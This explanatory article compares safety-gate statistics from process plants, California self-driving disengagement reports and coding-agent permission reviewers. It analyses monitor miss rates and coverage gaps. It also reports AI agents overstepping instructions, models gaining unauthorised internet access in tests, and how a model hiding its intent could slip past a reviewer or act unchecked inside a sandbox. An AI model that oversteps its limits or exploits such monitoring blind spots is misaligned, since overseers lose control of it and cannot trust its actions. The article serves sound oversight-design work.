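The chemical and energy industries have long relied on equipment that rarely acts. An emergency valve may stay open for years, ready to close if the pressure rises too far. If it seizes open, the plant runs as before, and nobody finds out until the valve has to close. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, therefore calls for periodic proof tests designed to reveal such hidden faults.

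For a single device, engineers estimate the average probability that it will fail when needed as

PFD ≈ λT / 2

Here λ is the rate of dangerous hidden faults and T is the time between proof tests. The formula assumes that λT is small and that each test finds every hidden fault. A fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two tests, so on average it stays hidden for half the interval. If a valve develops a dangerous fault once in 50 years, λ is 0.02 per year. The valve then has a 1% chance of failing when needed if it is tested every year, and about a 10% chance if it is tested every ten years.

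If a valve has never had to act, its operating record provides no evidence about hidden faults. The same is true of a safety gate that has never activated. The proof test for such a gate is known-positive replay, which means running inputs that should trigger it. A valve can seize with age, but software usually stops working because someone changed something, so a replay is due after every relevant change as well as on a schedule.

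### Demands as a warning

A plant's risk also depends on how often it needs its safety equipment. If a shutdown system has a 1% chance of failing when needed and the plant needs it once in ten years, an unprotected event should occur about once in 1,000 years. If the plant needs the same equipment once a year, such an event should occur about once in 100 years. Hexagon, an industrial software company, therefore recommends comparing a plant's actual demand rate and test results with the rates its designers assumed.

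One good reason to welcome a low activation rate is that fewer forbidden transfers get past the gate when the policy proposes fewer of them. A gate that misses 1% of forbidden transfers will let through about one a month if the policy proposes 100 a month, and about one a year if it proposes 8 a month. The miss rate has to be measured in a separate test, since the log doesn't record misses.

The petroleum industry treats demands on safety systems as warnings, even when the systems work. Each demand means that the ordinary controls let the process get close enough to danger for a safety system to act. *Recommended Practice 754*, a guide from the American Petroleum Institute (API), sorts safety indicators for refineries and petrochemical plants into four tiers, the upper two suited to public reporting and the lower two used internally. It places demands on safety systems in Tier 3, which API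 describes as challenges to a plant's barriers that stopped short of more serious consequences. *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide for the chemical industry from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, similarly lists challenges to protection layers as near misses.

A low count can also mean that a plant is poorly monitored. According to iFactory's *Process Safety Leading Indicators API RP 754 Tier 1 to 4*, more findings in the lower tiers often reflect active monitoring, while plants that don't track them miss the warning signs. iFactory sells monitoring software, so it has an interest in this claim, but the reasoning is sound. Managers who are rewarded for a low count also have a reason to classify a demand as something else or to leave a safety system switched off.

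A bypassed safety system cannot record a demand. Mellbom and Hendi (2020), in *Top Key Performance Indicators Measurable through Safety Instrumented Systems*, list bypasses and faulty devices among the most common things to track. For the payment agent, this means recording every hour the gate was off and every payment that bypassed it.

### California's disengagement reports

The best-known public record of interventions in an AI system comes from California, where companies testing self-driving cars had to report disengagements. A disengagement occurs when the technology fails or when safety requires the test driver to take over. The driver is the safety gate, and disengagements per mile are the activation rate. According to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, companies logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025.

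Safety researchers objected to using this rate to compare companies. The count rises when a cautious driver takes over early and falls when a driver accepts more danger by waiting to see what the car will do. An empty highway also has fewer hazards per mile than a crowded city centre. A takeover does not show what would have happened without it, since the car might have braked in time. A company could therefore improve its rate by choosing easier roads or telling its drivers to wait longer, without making its software safer.

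The reports also left out much of the driving. They did not cover simulation, and the state did not require them for cars operating under deployment permits, which companies need for commercial service. A company that moved its cars from testing to commercial service could therefore stop reporting disengagements even if they still occurred.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing disengagement reports with measures that give "a more precise picture of safety-relevant events". It adopted new rules in April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* lists system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking among the new measures. The department's proposal also included police notices of traffic violations. Autonomous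 Vehicle International reports that some rules took effect at once and others will follow in stages.

The new measures depend less on when a test driver decides to step in. They still need careful reading, because hard braking may be the right response to a child running into the road, and police issue notices only for violations an officer has seen.

### Permission checks on coding agents

AI developers have begun to publish similar figures for coding agents. OpenAI's agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and blocks network access. When it needs to exceed those limits, a feature called Auto-review sends the request to another model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Codex carried out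 9,280 of them inside the sandbox and sent 720 for review. The reviewer denied 7. Codex then found a safer way to continue in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

Claude Code has a comparable feature called auto mode. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a quick filter that errs towards blocking, followed by a slower check of whatever the filter flags. The table compares the published rates.

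| Record | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, internal use | Denials per reviewed action | 1% |
| Codex, internal use | Denials per action of any kind | 0.07% |
| Claude Code, quick filter alone | Harmless tool calls blocked | 8.5% |
| Claude Code, both stages | Harmless tool calls blocked | 0.4% |
| Claude Code, manual approval | Permission prompts that users reject | 3% |
| Claude Code at one company, Gusto | Sessions with at least one denial | about 10% |

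Both Codex rates are based on the same seven denials. For Claude Code, the figure for the same tool calls is 8.5% without the slower check and 0.4% with it.

At Gusto, 10% of sessions had at least one denial, which Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But false alarms could produce the same figure. If the gate wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless calls, a session with 26 independent harmless calls has a 10% chance of at least one denial (1 − 0.996²⁶). Someone would have to read the denials and judge which were correct to find out how useful the gate was.

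None of these rates measures what the gates miss. Trębacz and colleagues tested their reviewer on artificial cases because OpenAI's internal traffic "undersamples the long tail of possibly dangerous scenarios". The reviewer denied 90.3% of cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions in a harmful way, and 99.3% of the main kinds of prompt injection. They caution that a model hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look innocent, or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

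Anthropic also tested its gate on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far, and the gate missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample left out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

### When a person is the gate

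Users of Claude Code who approve actions by hand accept 97% of requests, which could mean that nearly all the requests are safe or that users have stopped reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations. During a coding task, 1,053 paid testers each saw one permission request whose text had been replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

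Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. In an operating log, that decline would look like an agent becoming safer. Because every tester in the experiment faced a dangerous command, the researchers knew how many there were to catch and could tell that testers were missing more of them. The testers were not working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to make auto mode the default.

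Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less conclusive. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work. The safety systems may also have flagged sessions differently in the two groups.

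Many sessions have no gate. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission requests switched off. Codex users can choose a setting under which, according to OpenAI's documentation, "there is nothing to review". Zero denials in the logs of such sessions would be a vacuous pass, because there were no requests to deny.

### Activity that monitors did not cover

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a gap in filter coverage that Anthropic disclosed in an August 2026 risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone make biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rated its answers. About 50,000 people had access. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the filters recorded no alarms from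 about 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic could investigate because it still had the conversations; the gate's verdicts alone would not have been enough. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate tests of the safeguards, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic still concluded that other gaps it did not know about had become more likely.

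Coverage can also depend on a technical choice that seems unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a system that reviews agents' reasoning and actions for cases where an agent may have misread its instructions in a consequential matter. For the models it covers, the system monitors requests sent through OpenAI's Responses interface for developers, but not those sent through its Chat Completions interface. A payment agent built on Chat Completions would never produce an alert from this system, whatever it did.

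Even for the requests it covers, "monitoring can miss issues or flag legitimate activity", according to OpenAI. The review runs while the agent works, so a transfer may already have gone through when an alert arrives. OpenAI also says its alerts are not a complete audit history, so the operator still needs the bank's own record of payments.

Reviewing only a sample of records makes rare events easy to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search for cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the open internet during cybersecurity tests. One of the four cases dated from January 2026 but was not discovered until August. If an auditor had read a random 1% of the transcripts, and each case was in a single transcript, the chance of finding at least one of the four would have been about 4%. Anthropic acknowledges that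 its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe.

Alarm reviewers can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models learn. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. If the payment agent's operator counts only activations that a reviewer has confirmed, the count could reach zero while the gate is still catching real attacks. It would help reveal such mistakes if the operator kept dismissed alarms in the log and had a second person recheck a random share of them.
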